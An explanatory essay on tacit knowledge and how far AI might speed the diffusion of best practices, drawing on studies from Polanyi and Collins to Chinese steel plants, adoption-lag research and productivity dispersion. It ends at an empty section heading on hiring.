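# Tacit knowledge and how fast AI could spread best practices through an economy

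## Tacit knowledge and why it might slow an economy down

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot fully put into words, such as a technician's sense that a machine is about to fail. Codified knowledge is knowledge that someone has recorded, for example in a manual, a formula, or a set of engineering drawings, so that others can use it without the author's help. Most skilled work requires both kinds of knowledge.

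Economists care about the distinction because codified knowledge, such as a manual, is easy to copy, while passing on the ability to do a job, called know-how transfer, usually requires people to spend time working together. If much of what makes a firm good is unwritten, then a best practice, meaning the most productive known way of doing a given job, will spread slowly even among firms that want it and can pay for it. The spread of a practice or technology among those who could use it is called diffusion. AI systems might speed up diffusion because they can learn some unwritten skills from examples, and what they have learned is easy to copy. How much they could speed it up depends on how much of today's delay comes from slow know-how transfer rather than other causes.

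### What Polanyi meant

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. *Michael Polanyi and Technology* (Beira, 2026) reports that he also had experience with industry, co-owning several patents and contributing to the patent for the krypton lamp. His philosophy accordingly discusses factories as well as laboratories. In a passage of *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that Beira quotes, Polanyi observed that even making cloth or steel involves some "unspecifiable know-how", on which both the efficiency of the work and the quality of the product depend.

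In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell," and gave riding a bicycle as the first example. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to say how, and can do so even if their theory of it is entirely wrong. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing focal knowing, which is the cyclist's attention to the ride as a whole, from subsidiary knowing, which is the cyclist's reliance on the many small muscular movements that contribute to it. People know something tacitly when they know it only by relying on it. Shifting their attention to the details spoils the performance. For example, batsmen who look at the bat instead of the ball miss the stroke. Recognition works in the same way. A medical student can memorise the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but Polanyi thought the list useless until the student had learned to apply it at the bedside.

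Polanyi accepted that motion studies, which break a skilled movement into its parts, can reveal things about a skill that the worker could not have said, and so make the knowledge less tacit. But he argued that nobody acquires a skill by learning its parts, because the learner still has to find the knack of putting them together. He also answered the objection that skills must be tellable because teachers convey them every day. A lesson succeeds, he replied, only when the pupil makes an intelligent effort to get from the instruction to the act, and in doing so discovers something the teacher was unable to say. Apprenticeship is valuable for this reason. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* reproduces a line from *Personal Knowledge* in which the apprentice picks up even rules "not explicitly known to the master himself".

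On this view, even codified knowledge is partly tacit, because a reader has to understand what is written. Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, describes the problem as a regress in which a message needs a codebook to explain it, and that codebook needs another. People escape the regress by using knowledge they already have. A new hire may learn very little from a maintenance manual that gives an experienced mechanic everything he needs, so whether a practice counts as codified depends partly on who is reading.

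Economists who borrowed the term have used it loosely. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) took a sceptical view of it in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, and Kimble quotes their complaint that the notion had become "unproductively amorphous". The complaint is fair, because much of what people call tacit is knowledge that a competent person could explain in a few hours if they had a reason to.

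### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

The best-known field study of the problem concerns the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, where an electrical discharge tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one early in 1968 and kept it classified until announcing it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members at length. He later visited the North American laboratories where the technique originated.

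Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. Collins mapped twelve links through which the skill had passed, and in four of them a person had moved to work elsewhere for a time. Intermediaries who lacked the skill were no help. Respondents twice described failing to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device. Even firms that bought patent licences received continuing advice along with their engineering drawings.

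The papers fell short partly because their authors did not know which details mattered. One experienced physicist noticed that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, a component that everyone had thought insignificant. The source laboratory also supplied equations for the curved profile of the electrodes, which implied that the machining had to be very precise. One British laboratory found the machining impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well. The struggling laboratory did not know that the electrodes could be imprecise, and Collins estimated that it lost perhaps six months and £2,000 as a result.

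Scientists deliberately withheld some of what they knew. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains enough to show that its authors have done something, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Another scientist admitted telling visitors the truth, but not all of it. University groups feared that larger laboratories would take their ideas and get ahead.

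This case covers one craft in its first few years, and Collins conceded that the field suited his argument unusually well. It was new, so few of the scientists had learned the relevant skills in training, and it was experimental, so the missing skills were easy to see. He did not rule out that someone might build the laser from published instructions. A much more detailed article, with scale drawings and part numbers, had recently appeared, and an American laboratory was working from it, although the laboratory began by telephoning the authors. Two firms were by then manufacturing the laser, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. Buying a machine can spare the buyer from learning how to make it, which is one ordinary way tacit knowledge stops being an obstacle.

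### Unsayable, unwritten and secret

The laser builders lacked knowledge for several reasons, and the word "tacit" tends to hide the differences. Some of the knowledge was impossible to put into words. Some was easy to state, but the people who had it hadn't bothered to write it down or hadn't realised they should. Some was held by people who chose not to share it.

A later case shows all of these at once. For about twenty years, a Moscow group reported that sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, keep ringing for an extraordinarily long time, and no Western laboratory could reproduce the measurement. A team in Glasgow finally did so in June 1999, after members had visited Moscow and a Russian physicist had worked with them in Scotland. Collins, who watched part of the work, describes it in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). The Russian hung the crystal on a very short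 thread and did most trial runs in a rougher vacuum, which halved the pumping time. Either trick could be explained in a sentence, and a published Russian diagram even showed the short thread, though readers could easily have assumed it wasn't drawn to scale. Greasing the thread was harder to explain, because too much or too little grease ruined the reading and the experimenters judged the amount by feel. One method was to draw the silk thread across the bridge of the nose or behind the ear. The Russians were also apparently secretive, letting outsiders go on thinking that they might have special crystals of military origin.

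Collins reasonably counts concealment as a kind of tacit knowledge, because a laboratory visit overcomes it along with the other kinds. But it is better to treat concealment separately when asking what AI could change, because each obstacle needs a different solution.

Knowledge goes unwritten mainly because experts are busy and do not know which of their habits a newcomer would miss. Cheap recording, transcription and patient questioning address both problems and produce a text that people can read.

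Interviews can't capture knowledge that nobody can articulate, but a machine-learning system can learn a skill without being told the rule. Given many examples of the skill in use, preferably with a record of how each turned out, it adjusts itself until its own responses match the good ones. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI thereby extracts know-how that used to lie in human perception and practice, and turns it into something firms can store centrally and copy at negligible cost. Talamàs (2026), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, calls the result "machine tacit knowledge", codified for machines but not for humans. A skill in this form could pass from one computer to another and still be as hard to explain to a person as before.

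There are two reasons to be cautious about how far this reaches. First, a system can learn only from what somebody has recorded, and the Glasgow thread-greasers left few records. Second, knowing facts is different from knowing how to do something. *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, a reply to Cowan and his colleagues, treats this distinction as fundamental. One of the main illustrations in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig is a retailer's headquarters that uses sales data to learn what a local shopkeeper once knew about stock and customers' tastes. Such information about local circumstances is valuable, but the example is weak evidence that AI can acquire the shopkeeper's skill in running the shop.

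The owner of a secret could write it down today but prefers not to. Better tools for capturing know-how don't change that preference, and may strengthen it. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's economic model, local managers have bargaining power because nobody can take their knowledge from them, and AI removes that protection.

### Five steps from one firm to another

Two hypothetical mills weave the same cloth. One is a frontier firm, among the most productive in its industry, and the other is a laggard, well behind. The frontier mill's looms rarely stop because its mechanics service them on a schedule, log every stoppage, and catch problems early from a change in a loom's sound or the feel of a bearing. For these maintenance practices to take hold in the laggard mill, five things have to happen.

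The owner has to hear of the practice, which involves hardly any tacit knowledge. Print is a good way to spread the news. Most of the British physicists first learned of the TEA laser from a short note in *New Scientist*.

The owner then has to believe that the practice pays. Taking a working loom out of service reduces output today, and the benefit may be hard to see. Tacit knowledge indirectly makes this belief harder to hold, because beginners do badly at skilled work and can easily take their early failures as proof that the method is worthless. The Glasgow physicists came home from a few days in Moscow convinced that the sapphire result was real, although they had not seen it achieved. Collins found that this trust kept them going through months of failure. Working with good practitioners had taught them how hard the measurement was and therefore how long to persist.

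The laggard must then learn to do it, and this is the step where tacit knowledge matters most. It can copy the service schedule and the log sheet in an afternoon, but learning to hear when a loom is failing takes much longer. The owner will have to hire a mechanic from the better mill, send someone there to work, or let the staff learn from breakdowns.

To adopt the practice, the mill must also buy a stock of spare parts, leave idle time in the production plan, and perhaps stop paying weavers only by the metre of cloth. Economists call this complementary investment. It depends far more on money, delivery times and managerial authority than on unwritten skill, although a firm needs some know-how to buy the right things, as in the case of the over-precise electrodes.

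Finally, the mill has to use the practice on every loom and every shift. The gap between a first trial and routine use can be long, and the mechanics' judgement keeps improving throughout it. Studies of whole countries similarly measure the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country, separately from the intensity of use, which is how much the country uses the technology once it has arrived.

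Suppose now that AI made the learning nearly instant. How much sooner would the second mill, or a whole economy of such mills, finish the process? A little arithmetic shows what the answer turns on. Let T be the total delay and s the know-how share, the fraction of that delay due to slow know-how transfer. If know-how passes k times faster and nothing else changes, the delay becomes

T × (1 − s + s/k).

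However large k grows, the delay cannot fall below (1 − s)T, so diffusion can speed up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s). Perfect and immediate teaching would make diffusion twice as fast if the know-how share were one half, only a quarter faster if it were one fifth, and ten times as fast if it were nine tenths. These shares are illustrative.

The share is harder to estimate than the formula suggests. It covers more than the learning step, because slow-moving know-how also causes some of the delay in believing and in reaching full use. The formula also assumes that the delays follow one another. If the mill trains its mechanics while it waits for spare parts, instant training may save it no time. The formula can also understate the time saved, because an owner who knows that the staff will learn quickly has more reason to start and may stop putting the decision off. And if firms can copy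 AI workers with their skills intact, the laggard may skip some of the learning, though it would still have to decide that the practice was worth having and find the money for the parts.

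## How long technologies and good practices take to spread

How much time AI could save depends partly on the total delay, T, which economists have measured in several ways. Some track the share of potential users who have adopted a technology each year. Others estimate when a technology reached each country, or compare the productivity of plants in the same industry. Their estimates range from about two years to more than a century, partly because they study different technologies and partly because they measure different things.

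### Hybrid corn and the S-shaped curve

Hybrid corn is seed that breeders produce by crossing inbred lines of maize. It yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than the varieties American farmers had grown before, and where conditions were good it took over quickly. In Iowa, hybrids covered 6% of the corn acreage in 1935 and 90% in 1940. The economist Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped curve, the logistic, to the records of 31 states. In the notation of later studies, the curve is

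Y = δ1 / (1 + exp(−(δ2 + δ3t))).

Y is the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids in year t. δ1 is the ceiling, the share at which adoption settles, and δ3 is the speed of adoption. δ2 shifts the curve earlier or later without changing its shape, and adoption reaches half its ceiling when t = −δ2/δ3. Growth is slow at first because few farmers have adopted, fastest at the midpoint, and slow again near the end because few have yet to adopt.

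The time adoption takes to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling depends only on δ3. Writing y for Y/δ1 and rearranging the formula gives

ln(y/(1 − y)) = δ2 + δ3t.

The left side equals −ln 9 when y is 0.1 and ln 9 when y is 0.9, so it has to rise by 2 ln 9, or ln 81 (about 4.39). The right side rises by δ3 each year, so y takes ln(81)/δ3 years to go from 0.1 to 0.9. The last column of this table shows this time for four states, calculated from Griliches's estimates.

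| State | Year adoption passed 10% of its ceiling | Speed (δ3) | Ceiling (δ1) | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Kentucky | 1940 | 0.59 | 90% | 7.4 |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 80% | 12.9 |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 80% | 8.6 |

Griliches showed that Alabama's farmers were not responsible for most of the state's delay in adopting hybrid corn. A hybrid suits only a certain growing season and certain pests, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region, and seed companies went first to the places where they expected to sell the most. Good hybrids for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. On the fitted curves, Alabama passed 10% adoption 12 years after Iowa and reached 90% of its ceiling about 16 years after Iowa did, so faster learning by farmers could have removed only a small part of the gap. Faster learning by breeders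 might have removed more, since public experiment stations that released their inbred lines made it cheaper for seed companies to enter a region.

Once farmers could buy the seed, they switched fastest where it paid best. The percentage gain in yield was similar everywhere, so the gain in bushels was largest on land that already yielded well. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) suggests that farmers also notice a large difference sooner. Almost every farmer planted hybrids on only part of the farm at first, and most expanded later. In terms of the two mills described earlier, these farmers were mainly deciding whether to believe in the practice. They had little to learn about carrying it out, because the breeder had already done the skilled work of producing the seed.

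Iowa's four years are therefore a demanding benchmark. Farmers could buy the new technology, test it cheaply, and use it with skills they already had. Few management practices have all of these advantages. Seeds have not obviously spread much faster since. Genetically modified cotton took roughly ten years to cover 80% of cotton land in the US and five years in South Africa, where approval was simpler, according to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property.

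The curve describes the pace of adoption but does not explain it. Griliches treated it as a summary device, somewhat more sophisticated than an average. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) reviews two families of theory that both produce an S-shape. In epidemic models, people learn about a technology from those who already use it, much as they might catch a disease. In rank models, firms differ in size, skills, and other characteristics that determine when adoption is worthwhile. AI that passed on know-how could greatly speed up the spread of knowledge, but it would do much less for a firm that was waiting for the price to fall. We cannot tell from a measured δ3 which is happening, so even a perfectly fitted curve leaves the know-how share s unknown.

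### From one country to another

The logistic curve works well for the share of farmers or acres that have adopted something, because a share cannot exceed 100%, but badly for measures such as telephones per person or kilowatt-hours of electricity, which can keep growing long after everyone has started using the technology. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) assembled data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that the logistic does not fit when diffusion is measured by the amount of use. Later studies therefore estimate both the adoption lag and the intensity of use for each country and technology.

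Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. They calculated that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries. Adoption times varied widely. In the 2008 version of the paper, the average was 47 years and the standard deviation was 39. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation and differences between countries only 18%, so the overall average is a poor guide to how fast a particular technology spreads.

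Separating the lag from the intensity takes some care. Suppose a country had few telephones in 1950. It might have received the telephone late, or it might have had it for decades and used it sparingly, and a single year's count cannot distinguish the two. The economists instead use the shape of the curve over time. If we leave out the effects of income and of nationwide trends, their equation is roughly

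ln(use) = level + trend + β ln(t − τ − D),

where τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so that t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The last term adds β/5 to the growth rate five years after arrival, but only β/30 thirty years after. A country whose growth is still slowing sharply must have received the technology recently. If growth has settled down and use remains low, the technology has been there for a long time and the country simply uses less of it. On a graph, a longer lag moves the curve to the right and a lower intensity moves it down.

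This method assumes that the curve bends the same way everywhere. Comin and Mestieri tested this assumption in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017) and could not reject it for 94% of their country-technology pairs. The method also needs data from the early years, when the curve is still bending. Comin and Mestieri discarded about a third of the pairs because the estimated lag was imprecise or implied that a country had adopted something well before its invention.

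Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that a technology reached a country an average of 42 years after its invention. They compared 17 rich countries, which they call Western although the group includes Japan, with the rest of the world. Lags have shortened everywhere, but faster outside the West, so new technologies now reach poor countries not long after rich ones. However, the gap in how intensively countries use a technology is wider for more recent inventions. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47% as intensively as Western ones did. They were only about 18% behind for spindles, invented in 1779, but more than 70% behind for cars.

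Comin and Mestieri calculate that the slow arrival of technologies accounts for much of the divergence in incomes during the nineteenth century, while low intensity of use accounts for the divergence during the twentieth. If that is right, most of the loss now comes after a technology has arrived, and AI would recover little of it by getting technologies to countries sooner. Unwritten know-how is one plausible reason for low use, as are taxes, missing roads, and lack of credit. Comin and Mestieri deliberately do not try to determine which matters most.

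Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding mobile networks, electric cars, and solar and wind power. The average lag was 41 years, close to the earlier estimate, and developing economies used technologies at 53% of the intensity of advanced ones. The finding that has drawn the most attention is that lags have shortened. Their abstract reports a fall from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. The 15-year figure is hard to reconcile with their own estimates, because the only technologies in the study that date from after 2000 are 3G and 4G mobile networks, whose average lags are 7 and 2 years.

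The choice of starting dates also exaggerates the acceleration. Fink and colleagues date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, which leaves out its years of development, but they date solar power from the first silicon cell, which Bell Labs made in 1954, and electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973. Recent technologies also cannot yet have long lags, because the data end in 2023, only 14 years after 4G's launch. This second problem affects older technologies less, and their average lags fell too, from 119 years for steam and motor ships to 51 for the telephone and 37 for synthetic fibres. Lags have therefore probably shortened, but the figures for mobile networks are a poor basis for extrapolation.

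The evidence that poor countries are catching up in how intensively they use new technologies comes from the same three generations of mobile network, 2G, 3G and 4G. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies are at 110%, 98% and 135% of the advanced level, respectively. However, the underlying data count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Developing economies are at about 44% of the advanced level for the internet and about 50% for personal computers. Building masts has brought mobile coverage in poor countries up to the level of rich ones, but there is little evidence that people in poor countries now use new technologies as intensively as people in rich ones.

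### Good and bad plants in the same industry

Written knowledge crosses borders much faster than it used to. WIPO reports that the time before a patent receives its first citation from abroad has halved in fifty years, and that foreign inventors now cite patents about as quickly as domestic inventors. But access to knowledge doesn't guarantee the ability to use it. The United States takes three years on average to build on a breakthrough invention from India, while India itself takes eleven. Large differences also remain between businesses that work under the same laws and can read the same manuals.

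Economists usually compare businesses by total factor productivity, which is output beyond what measured labour and capital explain, and in factory studies they generally account for materials too. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010) reports that in a typical narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile made 1.92 times as much output as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. The ratios for China and India were above 5. Fox and Smeets found an average ratio of 3.27 in eight Danish industries, including some services, so large gaps also occur outside factories and in rich countries.

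More recent US figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024), which works with the Census Bureau to track 86 manufacturing industries from 1987 to 2021. It compares plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles, a narrower range than Syverson's. In the average industry in 2021, the more productive plant produced about 2.6 times as much per hour of work, up from 2.3 times in 1987. Much of that difference reflects equipment and materials. The ratio for total factor productivity, which accounts for those inputs, was only 1.7, up from 1.6. Small plants also affect the trend. When the Bureau weights plants by the inputs they use, the gap in total factor productivity hardly widens, but it doesn't narrow either, despite more than thirty years of cheaper computing and communication.

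The size of such a gap alone does not tell us how slowly good practices spread, because a wide gap can persist while plants keep changing places, with new differences opening up as old ones close. Converting the gap into a delay requires assuming that each laggard stays in its place. On that assumption, if the best plants improved by 1% a year and the others followed the same path, a plant with 1.7 times lower productivity would be about 53 years behind. At 2% a year it would be 27 years behind. But the evidence on persistence suggests a good deal of movement. Syverson reports that if a plant is ahead of its industry one year, about 60 to 80% of its lead typically remains a year later. Taken literally, this means that a lead halves in one and a half to three years. Random errors in the data make leads seem to fade faster than they do, so the true halving time is longer, perhaps much longer.

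Economists have also long disagreed about what the gaps measure. Census records usually contain a plant's revenue and not the quantity it produced, so a plant with little local competition can charge high prices and appear efficient. Correcting for prices nevertheless widens the gaps, because efficient producers tend to charge less. Inputs are also hard to measure, since accounting values only roughly indicate how much useful machinery a plant has, and hours worked don't reflect differences in skill. Any input the statisticians miss gets counted as productivity, which is why Syverson describes productivity as partly a measure of economists' ignorance.

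Even the "narrow" industries are sometimes broad. The Bureau's beverage category includes soft drinks, bottled water, ice, beer, wine, and spirits. In 2021, a beverage plant at the 75th percentile had 1.8 times the total factor productivity of one at the 25th, compared with 1.3 times among makers of vehicle bodies and trailers. An ice plant can't close its gap with a distillery by copying the distillery's methods. Part of the measured dispersion therefore reflects product differences, prices, and missing inputs, and only the remainder reflects best practices that a less productive plant could adopt. Experiments that improve management at real firms give a better idea of the size of that remainder.

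### AI as the newest case

Generative AI is the fastest technology on record by the usual measure of arrival, which is how long a technology takes to reach countries around the world. The telegraph and the car took around four decades, according to WIPO, whereas ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. Fink and colleagues report that the US share of ChatGPT's traffic fell from more than 70% at launch to about a quarter within a month. By mid-2023 ChatGPT had roughly 500 million users a month, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products.

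As with 4G, some of this speed comes from measuring from the product launch, which leaves out decades of research. The more important reason is that new users needed only a device and an internet connection, which they already had, whereas the first car owners needed fuel stations, repair shops, and better roads. For AI tools of this kind, the adoption lag between countries is now close to zero.

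The intensity of use is much harder to judge, and counts of users are a poor guide to it. Suppose a mechanic in the laggard mill occasionally asks a chatbot about a noisy bearing, while another mill feeds years of stoppage records to an AI system, lets it schedule maintenance, and reorganises its shifts around the schedule. A survey of whether each mill uses AI would count both as adopters, although only the second has changed how it runs. The history of the car and the personal computer suggests that such differences can last for decades after a technology arrives.

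Nor can early figures show where adoption will end. When adoption is still far below its ceiling, the 1 in the denominator of the logistic is negligible and the curve is approximately

Y ≈ δ1 exp(δ2 + δ3t).

This is plain exponential growth. We can estimate the speed δ3 from the data, but we cannot separate the ceiling from the starting position, because a high ceiling with a late start produces the same early numbers as a low ceiling with an early start. A forecaster could fit the first few years of business use equally well with a final share of 30% or 90%. Griliches avoided this problem in the Corn Belt because he had data for almost the whole curve. He also warned that better hybrids would raise the ceiling, and AI systems are improving far faster than corn did.

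If firms were already using AI intensively, the effect should eventually appear in productivity statistics. US output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.8% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to official figures in FloorDaily's *Productivity Rose 0.3% in Q1* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that the annual increase had slowed to 2.1% by the third quarter, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. These figures may be too high. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) raises the possibility that the benchmark data for employment leave out unauthorised immigrants who are still working. If the official count misses some of their hours, output per hour looks higher than it is.

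Even with more than a billion people using AI, a real productivity gain could easily be too small to see in the growth figures at this stage. If AI raised output per hour by a fifth in one-twentieth of all work, productivity across the economy would rise by about 1%. Spread over three years, that is a third of a percentage point a year, or about half the difference between the first-quarter and third-quarter growth figures.

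## How know-how passes between people, and what it costs

Adoption lags and productivity gaps show how slowly good practices spread, but not how much of the delay comes from slow know-how transfer. For that we need evidence on what particular transfers cost, where they went wrong, and how plants fared when they received new machines but had no one to teach them how to use them. The owner of the laggard mill has four main ways to acquire the better mill's maintenance skills: an expert can come and train the mechanics, the mechanics can go to the better mill, the owner can hire someone who works there, or someone can write the method down.

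### The price of a transfer

Teece (1977), *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, studied 26 projects in which companies worked to get a manufacturing technology running in another country. Passing on the know-how accounted for 19% of total project costs on average, with a range of 2% to 59%, according to the summary in von Hippel (1994), *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*. Teece counted the value of the resources used to convey methods of organisation, quality control, and manufacturing procedures, but excluded the knowledge already contained in machines, blueprints, and technical specifications. Economists, by contrast, have often assumed that information costs almost nothing to pass on.

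On a $10 million plant, the average transfer cost would be $1.9 million. The typical laggard may face a higher cost, because both sides in these projects were cooperating fully and companies presumably avoided projects in which they expected the transfer to fail. The 19% is a share of money, not time, so it can't be used as the know-how share s. But Teece (2008), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, examined 20 international projects and found that companies could set up a foreign plant sooner by spending more. If know-how became cheaper to transfer, some firms would keep the saving and others would use it to open earlier.

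Von Hippel, who studies innovation, defines the "stickiness" of information as the extra expenditure needed to get it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. The definition covers both the difficulty of explaining the information and any price its owner charges. Like codification, stickiness depends on who is receiving the information.

### Copying inside one company

Good practices often do not pass easily from one division of a company to another, even though secrecy and legal obstacles matter less within a company than between companies. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, mentions that he frequently found twofold differences in performance between otherwise comparable units of the same firm. His survey covered 122 transfers of 38 practices, such as procedures for developing software, at eight companies, including Chevron and Rank Xerox. He sent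 questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit adopting it, and a third party, and received 271 replies.

Szulanski measured nine possible barriers and the difficulties that arose at each stage of a transfer. He analysed the answers with canonical correlation, which combines the barriers into one weighted sum and the difficulties into another, using the weights that make the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. The correlation was 0.87, and barriers with larger weights contributed more to it.

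| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| The recipient lacks the background to absorb the knowledge | 0.53 |
| People do not fully understand why the practice works | 0.34 |
| The two units have a distant or laborious relationship | 0.33 |
| The recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| The wider organisation gives transfers little support | 0.10 |
| The recipient doubts the source's reliability | 0.09 |
| The practice is unproven | 0.09 |
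| The source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| The recipient is poor at making new practices permanent | −0.25 |

The negative weight looks odd because it suggests that units that are bad at retaining practices had easier transfers. Szulanski attributes this to respondents describing each transfer only four to eight months after first use, when a unit that tends to keep its routines would still be keeping the old ones.

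Szulanski concludes that ignorance is a bigger obstacle to transfers than reluctance, though managers tend to blame jealousy between divisions and resistance to outside ideas. His data support this only moderately well. The main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires because many respondents had skipped questions. A second analysis with 142 kept the same three barriers at the top but reordered some of the others, so the smaller weights are unreliable. Respondents may also have understated their own reluctance, and a distant relationship between two units could reflect unwillingness as easily as lack of understanding. The sample largely missed transfers that were abandoned or that nobody had wanted enough to attempt.

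If the ranking is right, even a perfect description of the better unit's methods would not remove the largest barrier, which lies in what the recipient already knows. In *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, Jensen and Szulanski expected that adapting practices to local conditions would ease transfers across borders, but found that it made them harder. The second barrier in the table, uncertainty about why a practice works, may explain this result, because when nobody knows which details matter, any change may remove an important one.

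### Bringing in an expert

The best evidence on what training adds comes from Chinese steel plants of the 1950s. The Soviet Union had agreed to help China build large industrial complexes, including 20 steel clusters with 304 plants, each modelled on a Soviet plant. Every steel plant was due to receive modern Soviet machinery and training from a team of Soviet experts, who would stay for three years on average. Deliveries ran late, and in July 1960, as relations between the two governments collapsed, the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped sending equipment. By then 98 plants had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither and kept using old Chinese equipment. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows all 304 plants for four decades.

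Chance played a large part in what each plant received. Plants at Baotou, Tangshan, and Taiyuan were supposed to copy the same blast furnace works in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one meant for Taiyuan. The Soviet experts first had to learn to run the new furnaces themselves, and their translators were slow to learn Chinese. The experts trained the workers at Baotou but had to go home before they reached Tangshan. A specialist who visited in the early 1960s saw systematic quality control at Baotou. At Tangshan, which had the same kind of furnace, he saw workers copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapping enormous quantities of steel.

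Giorcelli and Li compare the plants with an equation that is, in outline,

ln(output) = plant effect + year effect + β × machines + γ × training.

The study estimates β and γ separately for each year before and after the transfer. β measures the advantage of plants with Soviet machines over plants with neither machines nor training, and γ measures the further advantage of plants that also had training. Both were close to zero in the five years before the transfers, which suggests that the plants had been following similar trends.

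Machines alone had no detectable effect on output in the first two years but raised it by 12.0% after seven. That gain then shrank and was no longer statistically significant after 20 years. Training added a further 7.9% after two years, 19.1% after 20, and 48.7% after 40. Productivity followed a similar pattern.

The experts taught mathematics, physics, and chemistry to engineers, and planning and quality control to supervisors. They also passed on working habits, such as systematic sampling and thorough machine inspections before each shift handover. Sampling cut the time to determine the composition of molten metal from 50 minutes to two, so workers could check quality while still making the steel. Plants with training did more preventive maintenance and had fewer unexpected stoppages, both of which the laggard mill needs. Much of this could have gone into a manual, so the study measures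 the value of instruction in general, not just tacit knowledge.

The 48.7% also includes much more than the effect of the original lessons. Trained plants opened technical schools and research laboratories, and they adopted later inventions sooner, such as continuous casting, which replaced the obsolete Soviet equipment. The training had made them better at learning, which fits Szulanski's finding about the recipient's background. No plant received experts without machines, so we cannot tell what training would have achieved on its own.

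Central planning probably helped the gap last. None of the 304 plants had closed by 2000, and Giorcelli and Li found no sign that skilled workers moved from the leading company, at Anshan, to the plants without training, although they could not track everyone. In a market economy, some of the weaker plants would have hired those workers or gone out of business. Know-how did spread to suppliers and customers. Those linked to a trained plant produced 20.3% more than those linked to a plant with machines but no training, and were 19.2% more productive. This may be partly because trained plants had run courses for engineers from related plants.

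Training beside an expert therefore seems to pass on almost everything, including the judgement that books leave out, but it takes years and there are only so many experts. Soviet records list 5,092 technical personnel working in China between 1952 and 1959. The wider programme employed about 5.5 million people, so even if every Soviet specialist worked on it, there was less than one for every thousand workers. Experts may also have their own reasons to teach slowly. Consultants offer a shorter, commercial version of this training, which economists have tested in experiments.

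### Sending people, or cakes, back and forth

Sending staff to see a practice is quicker than hosting an expert for three years. Visitors learn what good performance looks like and meet people they can call later. But it is hard to know what to look for, and visitors who run into trouble back home may find that they saw the decisive detail without noticing it.

Von Hippel describes a study he did with Marcie Tyre of 27 breakdowns in machines that assembled circuit boards. The machines' designers worked in a laboratory two or three hours' drive from the factory. They typically went to the factory to watch the fault and run tests, returned to the laboratory to analyse the results, and often had to go back for more. The work moved between the two sites about twice per problem on average, and up to seven times. None of the facts they needed was hard to convey, but nobody could tell in advance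 which facts those would be, and sending everything about the factory to the laboratory would have taken far more effort than the driving.

Firms can sometimes send an object instead of a person. In another of von Hippel's examples, a British supermarket chain asked a Danish bakery for a frozen cake for a kind of social gathering that Danes do not hold. The bakery posted prototypes, the chain's test kitchen baked and tasted them, and the bakers adjusted the recipe, going through five revised versions in three months. Neither side had to explain what it knew about baking or British parties. This works because cakes are cheap to make and send. A mill cannot get comments on a maintenance routine this way until somebody has tried it on real looms for a few months.

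People acquire some know-how only by using a product, so the manufacturer cannot teach it when the product is new. Von Hippel cites a jet engine whose maintenance costs fell to 30% of their initial level after a decade in service, as its users learned to look after it.

### Hiring someone who has done it

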